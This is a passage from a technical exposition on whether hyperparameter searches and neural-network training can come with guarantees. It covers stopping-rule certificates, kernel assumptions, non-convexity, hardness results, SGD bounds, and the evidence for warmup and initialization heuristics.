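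Under the first assumption, the probability 1 − δ is an average over many objectives drawn from the process. The owner has only one objective, and it was not drawn from that process, so the figure is useful only if the process describes such objectives well. The third assumption is doubtful for the photograph classifier too. All its trials use the same 5,000 validation photographs, so an unrepresentative sample shifts their scores together.

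Wang and colleagues tested the rule on objectives drawn from Gaussian processes, so the first assumption was true by construction. They set ε to 0.1 and δ to 5%, and ran each case with 50 seeds. In one version the search had the true kernel settings, and in the other it estimated them from its own trials. A run counted as a success if its final regret was at most ε.

| Hyperparameters | Noise | Most trials allowed | True settings: average stop | True settings: success | Estimated settings: average stop | Estimated settings: success |
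|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 128 | 76.6 | 100% | 29.4 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 128 | 115.2 | 100% | 38.2 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.003 | 512 | 483.3 | 100% | 123.9 | 72% |
| 6 | 0.005 | 512 | 509.9 | 100% | 79.9 | 60% |

With the true kernel settings, every run succeeded, but often without a certificate. The rule stopped 48, 24, 12 and 1 of the 50 runs in the four cases, and the rest used all their trials. The searches first came within ε of the best after about 6 trials with two hyperparameters and 10 to 12 with six, so certifying a good configuration took far longer than finding it.

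With estimated settings, the rule stopped the search much earlier and was often wrong. Runs that ignored the rule and used all their trials succeeded every time, so the search could still find good configurations with the kernel estimates. On the four-input Levy function, a standard test function, the success rate was 42% with the stopping rule and 98% without it.

Wang and colleagues also tuned two real classifiers, a random forest with five hyperparameters and a support vector machine with two. The success rates were 78% and 76%, compared with 94% and 88% for runs that used all their trials. Nobody knows the true optimum for these tasks, so success meant a validation error of at most 3% or 16.5%, depending on the task. A run that missed the threshold could still have had a small regret, so these rates don't measure how many certificates were false.

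Some mistakes in the kernel are harmless. When Wang and colleagues gave the surrogate a kernel smoother than the one that generated the objective, all 200 runs ended within ε of the best. Those tests had only two hyperparameters, though, and the larger failures in the table occurred with six.

### Why fitting the kernel breaks the guarantee

The formula for σ does not contain the measured accuracies y, so if the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty at a configuration depends only on which configurations were tried and how noisy the trials are. A series of very similar scores suggests that the function varies little, and standard software therefore estimates the kernel's settings from the scores. But the search chose which configurations to try, so the scores may be weak evidence about the regions it avoided.

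*Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) shows that a search using expected improvement, the acquisition function described earlier, converges to the optimum of any function in the kernel's function class when the Matérn kernel is fixed. But if the kernel's settings are estimated, there are smooth functions on which the search almost certainly stays at least some fixed distance from the optimum, even if it runs forever.

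The problem lies in the estimate of the function's overall scale. Each function in the class has a norm, which is larger for functions that vary more, or more abruptly. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the process's variance is R̂²/n, where n is the number of trials and R̂ is the smallest norm of any function that passes through all the scores, leaving aside its average level. R̂ cannot exceed the norm R of the true function, so the estimated standard deviation is at most R/√n, which is R/10 after 100 trials. The estimate shrinks the uncertainty over the whole space, including regions with no trials, and the search can stop sampling the region that contains the optimum. In a stopping rule, the same estimate would lower U in that region and could produce a false certificate.

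Bull's counterexample is an ordinary-looking function that is constant on some intervals. Such functions have probability zero under the Gaussian process model. Tuning problems may well contain flat stretches, such as where the learning rate is so high that every network performs at chance.

Bull gives two fixes. One leaves out the division by n and makes the search explore the whole space if all scores are equal. The other chooses the configuration at random in some trials, perhaps one in ten. Both restore convergence in the limit, but neither gives a certificate after a finite number of trials. As with L, any estimate of the norm from the trials may be far too low.

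### Declaring the bounds in advance

*Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* (Tavory and Cohen, 2026) uses trial results to reject kernels but not to choose one. Before the search, the owner writes a list of envelopes, each a complete specification of the bound μ + βσ with the kernel, its length scales, the noise level and β fixed. The search may choose its trials by any method, but the list cannot change once the search starts.

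Every trial then tests every envelope. Before the score arrives, the owner computes each envelope's upper limit for it from the earlier trials, with an allowance for noise. If the envelope is correct, the score exceeds this limit with probability at most q. The evidence against the envelope is a number E that starts at 1. Each trial multiplies it by

1 + η(V − q)

where V is 1 if the score exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, and η is a constant that the owner sets in advance. With q = 0.05 and η = 2, a score above the limit multiplies E by 2.9, and any other score multiplies it by 0.9. If scores exceed the limit exactly 5% of the time, the average factor is 1, so E behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, a result known as Ville's inequality. The owner can therefore delete any envelope whose E reaches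 20, and a correct envelope has at most a 5% chance of deletion, however long the search lasts. In this example, three scores above the limit in the first four trials are enough to delete an envelope.

The certificate uses the loosest surviving envelope, which is the one with the highest U. If a correct envelope is on the list and survives the tests, the highest U is at least as high as that envelope's U, even if the owner does not know which envelope is correct. Using the lowest U would favour an envelope that is too tight. If the tests rule out every envelope, the owner gets no certificate.

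Tavory and Cohen prove that the probability of ever issuing a false certificate is at most α_L + α_U + δ_U, where α_L is the probability that the lower bound on the incumbent fails, α_U is the probability that the correct envelope fails somewhere in the space, and δ_U is the probability that the tests delete the correct envelope. Adding envelopes to the list does not increase this total, but it can raise the highest U and make certificates rarer.

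In a simulation with three hyperparameters and 512 seeds, this method issued a correct certificate in 28.0% of runs, a false one in 9.1%, and none in the other 63%, so about a quarter of its certificates were false. Fitting a Gaussian process to the trials and then treating it as fixed gave correct certificates in 26.7% of runs and false ones in 18.3%. Declaring the envelopes in advance therefore halved the false certificates without reducing the correct ones.

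Tavory and Cohen also compared the method with picking one envelope from the list at random and using only that one. Testing the whole list produced 3.0 extra correct certificates for each extra false one with three hyperparameters, and 13.5 with four.

The risk bound holds only if the list contains a correct envelope, and the tests cannot establish that it does. They check envelopes only at the configurations the search tries, so an envelope that is right there but wrong elsewhere will probably pass. The owner's assumption is still weaker than Wang and colleagues', because it requires one of several kernels to be right, rather than a single kernel chosen beforehand.

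With more hyperparameters, a search usually yields no certificate. If 100 trials are spread evenly, neighbouring trials are about 10% of the range apart with two hyperparameters, 46% with six and 63% with ten. The envelopes are loose across such large gaps. Tavory and Cohen conclude that with tens or hundreds of trials, global bounds become weak once more than a few hyperparameters matter, unless the owner assumes some simpler structure.

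Without a certificate, the owner still has to decide when to stop searching. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose stopping when no untried configuration has an expected improvement greater than the cost of trying it. This requires measuring accuracy and computing time in the same unit, such as money. For two ways of choosing trials, they prove that the expected sum of regret and cost is no worse than if the search had stopped after its first trial. This guarantee is reasonable for a budget, but it sets no fixed limit on regret. If trials are expensive enough, the rule stops after the first one, however poor that configuration is.

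### How many trials a kernel can save

An owner can also use a kernel without assuming that the objective is a random draw. The owner instead assumes that the objective belongs to the kernel's class of functions and has a norm of at most R. This assumption is similar to the Lipschitz argument's limit of L on the slope, but it rules out more functions, so a guarantee may need fewer trials.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Bounds on the Worst-Case Complexity of Efficient Global Optimization*, give a general limit on this saving. Suppose a deterministic search guarantees a regret of at most ε for every function with norm up to R, using exact scores. The number of trials it needs is at least proportional to

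log N / log(R/ε)

where N is the smallest number of functions that can approximate the whole class to within 4ε. N measures how varied the allowed functions are. The proof resembles Nesterov's argument with the resisting oracle, but the opponent has to choose a function from the kernel's class.

The table gives the leading terms for R/ε = 100, or L/(2ε) = 100 in the Lipschitz case. The two middle rows leave out constant factors, which may depend on the number of hyperparameters, so the growth along each row is more informative than the individual figures. The Matérn row uses Bull's rate, (R/ε)^(d/ν). The squared exponential row gives Xu and colleagues' lower and upper bounds, which are still far apart.

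| Assumption | 2 hyperparameters | 5 hyperparameters | 10 hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 10,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Matérn kernel, ν = 5/2 | 40 | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| Squared exponential kernel | 1 to 21 | 10 to 2,100 | 450 to 4.3 million |
| Quadratic function | 3 | 15 | 55 |

The last row comes from a kernel whose functions have the form λᵀAλ. Such a function of ten hyperparameters has only 55 unknown coefficients, so 55 well-chosen exact trials determine it. The squared exponential kernel is less restrictive, but its functions are so smooth that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. If accuracy drops suddenly at some learning rate, no function in that class will match it exactly. The savings in the table are real, but they require assumptions that are harder to defend.

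These are worst-case figures. Xu and colleagues also ran two common search methods on randomly drawn functions with three inputs. The average regret was much lower than on functions designed to defeat the search, but a certificate has to cover the designed functions too.

### Assuming a single peak

Many people who have tuned a learning rate would expect accuracy to rise as the learning rate increases, reach a peak and then fall. Cutkosky, Das and Kong (2023) build a search on this property, called unimodality, in *Blackbox optimization of unimodal functions*. The search needs no kernel and no limit on how steeply accuracy changes.

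With one hyperparameter and exact scores, assuming unimodality lets the search discard part of the range by comparing two trials. If the score at 0.6 is higher than the score at 0.4, the peak cannot be below 0.4. Golden section search, a method from 1953, places its trials so that each new one removes about 38% of the remaining range. If the owner also knows that L = 2, and no two scores are equal, 12 trials are enough to certify a regret of one percentage point, compared with 100 for the grid.

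Without the limit on steepness, knowing that a function has a single peak does not bound the peak's height. Cutkosky and colleagues give the example of a function that is 1 at 0.7 and 0 everywhere else, whose single peak no search can be expected to find. For Lipschitz functions with constant L, they prove that the regret of their method after B noisy trials shrinks in proportion to (L/B)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The method does not require L, but an owner who doesn't know L cannot calculate the bound and so has no certificate.

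With several hyperparameters, Cutkosky and colleagues make a still weaker assumption, that there is a single peak along every line on which only one hyperparameter changes. Suppose that accuracy is 94% when learning rate and weight decay are both low, 95% when both are high, and 90% when one is low and the other high, with values in between given by linear interpolation. Along every such line, accuracy only rises, only falls or stays level, so the assumption holds. But a search that starts at 94% and changes one hyperparameter at a time finds only worse configurations. The guarantee is therefore of an approximate local optimum, a configuration that no change to a single hyperparameter would improve by much.

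Trials can refute the assumption of unimodality but can't confirm it, just as they can't rule out a hidden dip in the error. If accuracy at a middle learning rate is clearly lower than at learning rates on both sides, there is more than one peak. When scores are noisy, the owner needs enough repeats to show that the drop is not chance.

The owner can look at more detailed studies of similar problems. Cutkosky and colleagues trained an image classifier at 1,000 learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.1, six times each, and the average accuracy had roughly one peak. They also varied five hyperparameters of another classifier over five values each, with three runs per combination, or 9,375 runs in all. The lines they plotted through randomly chosen configurations were also approximately unimodal, but with only five points on each line, a second peak could easily fall between them. This evidence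 makes it sensible to assume unimodality when searching on a similar network, but a certificate would need it to hold exactly, or with a known limit on the exceptions.

### A certificate for one penalty strength

There are models for which the owner can derive a limit on how fast the score changes, instead of assuming one. Shibagaki, Karasuyama and colleagues (2015), in *Regularization Path of Cross-Validation Error Lower Bounds*, do this for linear classifiers with two classes. Training finds the weights w that minimise

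½‖w‖² + C Σ loss(example, w)

where the loss is convex in w, which means that it has no separate low points. The only hyperparameter is C. A small C keeps the weights small, and a large C fits the training examples more closely.

A classifier of this kind assigns an example x to the positive class if w·x is positive and to the negative class if w·x is negative. Suppose training at one value, C₀, gives the weights w₀. Because the training problem is convex, the weights for any other C lie in a ball around a multiple of w₀, and the ball grows as C moves away from C₀. This gives upper and lower limits on w·x for every validation example without retraining.

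For instance, suppose the classifier gets a positive example wrong, with w₀·x = −0.5 in units of ‖w₀‖‖x‖. At C = rC₀ with r > 1, w·x is at most −0.75 + 0.25r in the same units, which is negative for r below 3. A similar calculation for smaller C shows that w·x stays negative while r is above 1/3. Any classifier trained with C between C₀/3 and 3C₀ therefore misclassifies this example.

Counting the examples that must be wrong at each C gives a lower bound on the validation error near C₀. Training at more values of C adds more bounds, and the highest one applies at each point. No C in the range can have a lower validation error than the minimum of this combined bound, and subtracting that minimum from the best error found so far gives the certificate. The method also works if training stops slightly before the minimum of the training objective, because the remaining gradient determines how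 much to widen the limits. Someone who has finished a grid search can still calculate its certificate if the fitted weights are available.

In Shibagaki and colleagues' illustration, 39 values of C were enough to cover the range from 0.001 to 1,000. The best of them, 1.368, had a validation error within 0.1 of the lowest possible anywhere in that range. This is a proof about infinitely many untried values of C, and it doesn't require guessing L or a kernel. However, a tolerance of ten percentage points is loose, and a tighter one requires more training runs. The certificate also covers only the error on a particular validation set, or in cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set, and not the expected error on new examples.

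Shibagaki and colleagues' proof depends on convex training. For each C there is exactly one best set of weights, training can get arbitrarily close to it, and the gradient bounds the remaining distance. These facts relate the weights at one value of C to the weights at every other. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and two runs with the same weight decay can end with quite different weights. A small gradient at the end of a run does not show how far the weights are from the lowest loss, so the proof cannot extend a bound from one weight decay to another.

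## What training itself guarantees when the loss is non-convex

A loss function F is convex if, for any two weight vectors w and w′ and any t between 0 and 1,

F(tw + (1 − t)w′) ≤ tF(w) + (1 − t)F(w′)

If a loss is convex, then along the straight path from weights w to weights w′ it never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. If w′ has a lower loss than w, the loss must therefore slope downwards at w in the direction of w′, so the gradient at w cannot be zero. Every stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) is thus a global minimum. This guarantee applies when training a linear classifier with a convex loss, but not when training a neural network, whose loss is generally non-convex.

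### A network with two weights

A common building block of neural networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x, two such hidden units and the output

max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

Suppose the training set has two examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with the label 1, and the loss is the average squared error. The weights (1, −1) fit both examples exactly, because one unit responds to x = 1 and the other to x = −1. Swapping the two units gives (−1, 1), which computes the same function and so also has a loss of 0. The midpoint of these two weight vectors is (0, 0), where the network always outputs 0 and the loss is 1. The loss is therefore not convex, since a convex loss would also be 0 at the midpoint.

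This symmetry is harmless by itself. A layer of 512 hidden units has 512! orderings, a number with more than 1,100 digits, but every ordering computes the same function, so it doesn't matter which one training finds.

The same small network also has some minima that are worse than others. Starting from (0.2, −0.4), gradient descent with small steps reaches (1, −1), where the loss is 0. Starting from (0.2, 0.4), it stops at (0.4, 0.6), where the loss is 0.5. While both weights are positive, both units output 0 for x = −1, so no small change in the weights affects the error on that example. This makes (0.4, 0.6) a local minimum, and the gradient there does not show that a different start would have led to a perfect fit.

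### Finding the best weights exactly

Gradient descent does not always find the lowest loss, and complexity theory makes it unlikely that any fast algorithm does, even for tiny networks. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a network with n inputs and three units in two layers, where each unit outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds reproduce a given set of training examples. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give one for all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

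Blum and Rivest left open whether their result extends to units with smooth outputs, such as sigmoids. DasGupta (1995) proved a similar result for a three-unit network with a continuous activation function, and observed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed.

In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) studied networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer with any number of ReLUs. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit all the training examples exactly is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger. With only one output, the training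 problem is NP-complete.

The proof turns a system of equations into training data. Some of the examples fix the network's output everywhere except for the slope of one piece, which represents a variable X. An example placed where several such pieces overlap forces a sum, X + Y = Z. Because the two outputs have their kinks in the same places, the data can also force a product, XY = 1. An exact fit exists if and only if the equations have a solution. Some training sets of whole numbers can therefore be fit exactly only with irrational weights. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, had earlier proved the problem ∃ℝ-complete for networks with specially designed connections, and had conjectured that ordinary fully connected ones were just as hard. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the problem might be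 undecidable with activation functions that involve exponentials, which would mean that no algorithm always gives the right answer.

Settling for a local minimum does not avoid the difficulty in general. In *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, Murty and Kabadi (1987) studied the function xᵀDx over vectors x with no negative entries, where the matrix D may have negative eigenvalues. They proved that deciding whether x = 0 is a local minimum is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP). Substituting xᵢ = yᵢ² for each entry removes the restriction on signs and gives a polynomial of degree four. Its first and second derivatives are all zero at y = 0, so the usual derivative tests are inconclusive. The result makes it unlikely that any fast test for local minima works on all smooth functions, although this polynomial is not the loss of a neural network.

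These are all worst-case results. If the usual conjectures hold, no fast algorithm gives the right answer for every training set, but the proofs use training sets built to encode a hard problem. Ordinary collections of photographs are not built that way. Bertschinger and colleagues stress that good heuristics remain possible. The art gallery problem, which asks how few guards can watch over a whole building, is also ∃ℝ-complete, yet specialised heuristics solve it well in practice. Using a larger network can also remove the difficulty, because an exact fit always exists if there are more hidden units than training examples and no two examples contradict each other. Classifying photographs doesn't require an exact fit, though whether an approximate one is easier to find in the worst case is still an open question. The hardness results make a general guarantee very unlikely, but they are not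 a reason to expect any particular training run to fail.

### What stochastic gradient descent guarantees

The photograph classifier is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the gradient on a random batch at each step. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard guarantee for SGD, which needs three assumptions.

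1. The loss at the start is at most Δ above the lowest possible loss.
2. The gradient ∇F changes by at most M per unit of distance between weight vectors.
3. The batch gradient equals ∇F on average, and its mean squared error is at most s².

If the learning rate η is at most 1/M, each step then lowers the expected loss by at least

(η/2)‖∇F‖² − (M/2)η²s²

where the first term is the gain from moving downhill and the second is the damage from noise. The loss cannot fall by more than Δ in total. Adding up T steps therefore gives

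average of E‖∇F‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Mηs²

The best fixed learning rate makes the two terms on the right equal, and their sum is then 2√(2ΔMs²/T). For a small tolerance ε, this falls to ε² after

T = 8ΔMs²/ε⁴

steps. At a step picked at random from the run, the expected size of the gradient is then at most ε.

Because of the fourth power, guaranteeing a gradient one-tenth as large takes 10,000 times as many steps. Suppose that M = 10, s² = 1 and Δ = 2.3, about the cross-entropy loss of a network that gives ten classes equal probability. A hundred epochs on 45,000 photographs, in batches of 128, take about 35,000 steps, and the bound guarantees a gradient of about 0.27. A guarantee of 0.027 would require a million epochs.

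No other method can do much better under the same assumptions. Arjevani and colleagues construct functions on which every algorithm that uses noisy gradients needs on the order of ΔMs²/ε⁴ steps. On these functions, an algorithm must find about ΔM/ε² useful directions, and each gradient reveals at most one new one. Because of the noise, the next direction is visible in only a fraction ε²/s² of the steps.

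Even when SGD reaches a point with almost no gradient, that point may not be a minimum. The loss (1 − uv)², with two weights u and v, has zero gradient at u = v = 0, where the loss is 1. Increasing both weights from there lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it, so the point is a saddle. Noise tends to push training off saddles. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that SGD with a suitably shrinking learning rate converges only to local minima, apart from degenerate cases. But a local minimum can be as poor as (0.4, 0.6) in the small network.

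If the learning rate stays constant, SGD never settles, and noise can eventually carry it out of a poor minimum. Azizian and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions on the loss and the noise, the expected number of steps to reach the global minimum is roughly

exp(E/η)

where E grows with the height of the barriers that the run may have to cross and shrinks as the noise gets stronger. Halving the learning rate therefore roughly squares the time, so that a search of 1,000 steps becomes one of about a million. They checked the formula on a function of two variables with three minima, with 500 runs at each learning rate. Some runs went straight to the global minimum, but others first fell into a minimum on the far side of the start, and the time needed to escape from it dominated the average.

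Real networks do not satisfy the assumption about M, because the curvature of their loss can grow without limit as the weights grow. In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) replace M with a bound that depends on the size of the weights. For gradient descent on the full training set, they prove that the smallest squared gradient in T steps is at most a constant times 1/T^(1/k), where k is the number of layers. Their theorem covers feedforward networks of any width and depth with smooth activation functions, wherever training starts. But guaranteeing a gradient half as large takes 4ᵏ times as many steps, which is 256 times as many with four layers and 65,536 times as many with eight.

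The theorem also prescribes a learning rate. For a four-layer network on photographs with 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), that rate is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, far too small to use. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mu and Klabjan kept the part of the formula that depends on the current weights and loss, but replaced the constants with an adjustable multiplier. Training was faster and more stable than with comparable constant rates, but the multiplier is another hyperparameter, and the proof no longer applies to the training run.

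### Wide networks that fit everything

For very wide networks there are much stronger theorems, which seem to remove the problem altogether. Suppose a network has one output, N training examples, and a loss F equal to half the average squared error. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the N outputs with respect to the weights, and let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. Then

‖∇F‖² ≥ (2μ/N) F

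If μ is positive, the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. If μ also stays above a fixed positive level during training and the learning rate is small enough, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the loss, so the loss shrinks exponentially towards zero.

Many theorems establish this for wide networks with random initial weights. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Yuqing Wang, 2026) summarises their usual conditions. The width must typically be a high power of the number of examples and of the depth, and it must be larger still if some examples are very similar. The learning rate must be tiny, and the weights must stay close to their initial values. Keeping the weights close prevents μ from falling to near zero, but it also makes the network behave almost like a linear model with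 fixed features. In practice, networks change their features substantially as they learn.

Wang proves a theorem that allows ordinary learning rates and also covers transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It requires one layer to be wider than the number of examples times the dimension of the data. For 45,000 photographs with 3,072 inputs each, that is 138 million units, with more than 400 billion weights leading into them. Mu and Klabjan call this condition "highly unrealistic". The conclusion is also weaker, since it guarantees only that training gets close to a stationary point. Under the theorem's conditions, every stationary point is a global minimum except possibly some in a set of weight vectors with zero volume, and training may approach one of those exceptions. The theorem also doesn't cover random batches or weight decay, both of which the photograph classifier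 uses.

However, *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) proves that SGD fails to reach the lowest possible training loss with a probability that tends to one as ReLU networks grow. The same holds for Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. This happens because random initial weights leave some hidden units with a negative input for every possible example. Such a unit outputs 0 and has a gradient of 0, so training never changes it, although the network could reach a lower loss by using it.

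This theorem is compatible with the ones for wide networks because it assumes that no weights fit the training data exactly, which requires the training set to grow with the network. The theorem probably matters little for photographs. If inputs range from −1 to 1, a first-layer unit is inactive for every possible input only if its bias (the constant added to its weighted sum) is below minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights. With 3,072 weights and a bias drawn from the same normal distribution, the bias would have to be about 2,450 standard deviations below zero. Do and colleagues also point out that training may still end close to the lowest loss.

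Experiments are more encouraging than either group of theorems. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) describes a well-known result by Zhang and colleagues. Several standard image networks reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 even after the experimenters replaced all the labels with random ones, and training took about as long as with the correct labels. These networks were far narrower than the theorems require. Failing to fit the training images is therefore unlikely to be the main problem when training an image classifier of this kind.

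### Equally good fits, different models

A network that has memorised random labels is useless on new photographs, even though its training error is zero. Liu and colleagues asked whether the same can happen with correct labels. They trained networks on randomly labelled copies of the training photographs, then continued training from those weights with the correct labels. The table gives the average test accuracies over five runs for ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The average training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

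| Method used with the correct labels | Starting from random weights | Starting from weights that fit random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With random crops and flips of the photographs | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With both | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Networks that fit practically all the training photographs ranged from 56.0% to 94.7% accuracy on new ones. These networks are only near global minima, because cross-entropy loss approaches zero without reaching it. Plain SGD changed the weights, relative to their final size, only about a fifth as much from the bad start as from a random one, and stopped at a nearby solution that fit the training photographs. With the penalty and the altered photographs, training moved the weights much further from the bad start. That start was artificial, and Liu and colleagues note that ordinary random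 starts tend to give similar test accuracies. But the experiment shows that even a near-zero training loss does not guarantee a good model.

The learning rate also affects which minimum training finds. Near a minimum with curvature a, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa, so training can settle there only if a is below 2/η. A learning rate of 0.1 excludes minima with a curvature above 20, and a rate of 0.01 excludes only those above 200. Noise from small batches further restricts which minima training can settle in. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes a run that was approaching one global minimum with full-batch gradient descent. After a switch to SGD, the run left that minimum and converged to another with a slightly lower test error. So when the outer loop chooses a learning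 rate by its validation score, it is partly choosing among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

### What the score of a trial refers to

The best weights for new data are no easier to guarantee than the best weights for the training data. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves that training any fully connected network with ReLU or similar units has a positive probability of never approaching the lowest expected loss on new data that the architecture allows. This probability may be negligible, since the paper shows it to be high only for very deep networks.

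The outer search is still meaningful, because its objective f(λ) is well defined whether or not training finds a global minimum. This objective is the expected score of a training procedure run for a set time, including its initialisation and any learning-rate schedule. It doesn't measure how good the architecture could be with the best possible weights.

Suppose the owner of the photographs also searches over the number of hidden units in one layer. A network with 512 units can compute everything that one with 256 can, because the extra units have no effect if their outgoing weights are zero. With the best possible weights, the larger network's expected error is therefore no higher. Yet a trial might give 6.6% for the larger network and 6.2% for the smaller one, and this could be a real difference in f rather than noise if 100 epochs of training find worse weights for the larger network.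 The smaller network would then be the right choice for that procedure, but a different learning rate or a longer run could reverse the order. Even a certificate of zero regret would prove only that no other configuration in the search space does better with this procedure. The same architecture might still have better weights that no trial reached.

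## Heuristics in training and the evidence for them

Each trial in a hyperparameter search evaluates a whole training procedure, and most parts of that procedure are heuristics. A heuristic is a method people use because it tends to give good results, without proof that it will reach the optimum or come within a stated distance of it in the case at hand.

An approximation algorithm may miss the optimum too, but it has a proven bound on how far off it can be. Suppose a museum wants to place cameras at corridor junctions so that every corridor has a camera at one or both ends. A simple method picks any unwatched corridor, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until every corridor is watched. The picked corridors never share a junction, so any solution needs at least one camera for each of them. The method uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum. Nobody has a comparable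 bound for training an ordinary image classifier.

Other methods have a proof, but its assumptions don't hold for the problem being solved. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate provably approaches the lowest value of a smooth convex loss. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so gradient descent is a heuristic when used to train one. Proofs about easier problems can still suggest good methods, and several of the heuristics below came from them.

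### How large a step can be

The loss F(w) = hw²/2 has a single weight w and curvature h everywhere. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh, which, as shown earlier, determines which minima training can settle in. The table shows the results for h = 20, starting from w = 1.

| Learning rate η | Factor per step, 1 − 20η | w after 10 steps | w after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
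| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.10 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 6.2 | 9,100 |

Above η = 2/h, here 0.1, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so training diverges. With many weights, the curvature differs between directions, and the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit. A small learning rate avoids divergence but makes slow progress in directions with low curvature. Even at η = 0.09, just below the limit, 50 steps leave 64% of the error in a direction with a curvature of 0.1. A smaller rate would leave more, so it helps to train as close to the limit as possible without crossing it.

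### Starting weights

Deep networks once failed to train because signals died out or exploded on their way through the layers. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a remedy in 2010, and Kaiming He and colleagues adapted it to ReLUs in 2015. A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with mean zero. The mean square of this sum is n × Var(w) times the mean square of the inputs. The ReLU then sets the negative half of the outcomes to 0, which halves the mean square. To keep it constant from layer to layer, one therefore needs

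Var(w) = 2/n

If the variance is 1/n instead, each layer halves the mean square, so it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. The same calculation applies to the gradients, working backwards through the layers.

This proof covers averages over random weights before the first step. It doesn't cover the weights after training begins or establish which starting point leads to the best network. The starting scale also affects the curvature early in training, which in turn affects the need for warmup.

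### Warmup

Warmup raises the learning rate from zero, or near it, to its peak η over the first W steps, usually in a straight line:

η_t = ηt/W

*Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) traces warmup back at least to He and colleagues' 2016 image networks, which were first trained at a small constant learning rate. In 2017, Priya Goyal and colleagues introduced linear warmup, which raises the rate by equal steps, to make training with large batches work. Without warmup, training often diverges at a learning rate that would be stable later on.

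The quadratic suggests why warmup helps. If the curvature is 100 at the start, the limit on the learning rate is 0.02, and a run that starts at 0.1 diverges. If the curvature falls to 15 within a thousand steps, the limit rises to 0.13, and 0.1 is then safe. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, tested this explanation on several architectures, with both SGD and Adam, and concluded that by far the main benefit of warmup is that the network can tolerate a higher peak rate.

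Curvature has been observed to fall in two ways. With large starting weights, it tends to fall by itself early in training, and warmup gives it time to do so. Otherwise, the rising learning rate crosses the limit for stable training, the weights swing back and forth across the steep direction, and the loss jumps. These swings move the weights into a region of lower curvature, where training is stable again. If the learning rate is too far above the limit, training does not recover. Networks with small starting weights begin in a flat region and gain less from warmup.

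There is now a proof that covers part of this. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, assume that the curvature is at most

H₀ + H₁(F − F*)

where F* is the lowest possible loss. With H₀ = H₁ = 10, the bound is 100 when the loss is 9 above its minimum and 20 when it is 1 above, so the safe learning rate grows fivefold as the loss falls. For losses of this kind, they prove that gradient descent with a rate that rises in this way converges faster than with any fixed rate. They also prove that some simple networks satisfy the assumption, including one with a single attention layer. For language models of up to 410 million weights they checked it by measurement, and found that it described the early part of training well.

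It is still unclear how long warmup should last. Kalra and Barkeshli found that for a given peak learning rate, a longer warmup helped only marginally. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found larger effects in language models trained for up to 128,000 steps. At high peak rates, a longer warmup often gave a higher loss early in training but a lower one later, even when the runs with shorter and longer warmups were both stable. Their best runs spent 23% to 39% of all steps on warmup. Kalra and Barkeshli worked mostly with smaller problems, which may explain the difference.

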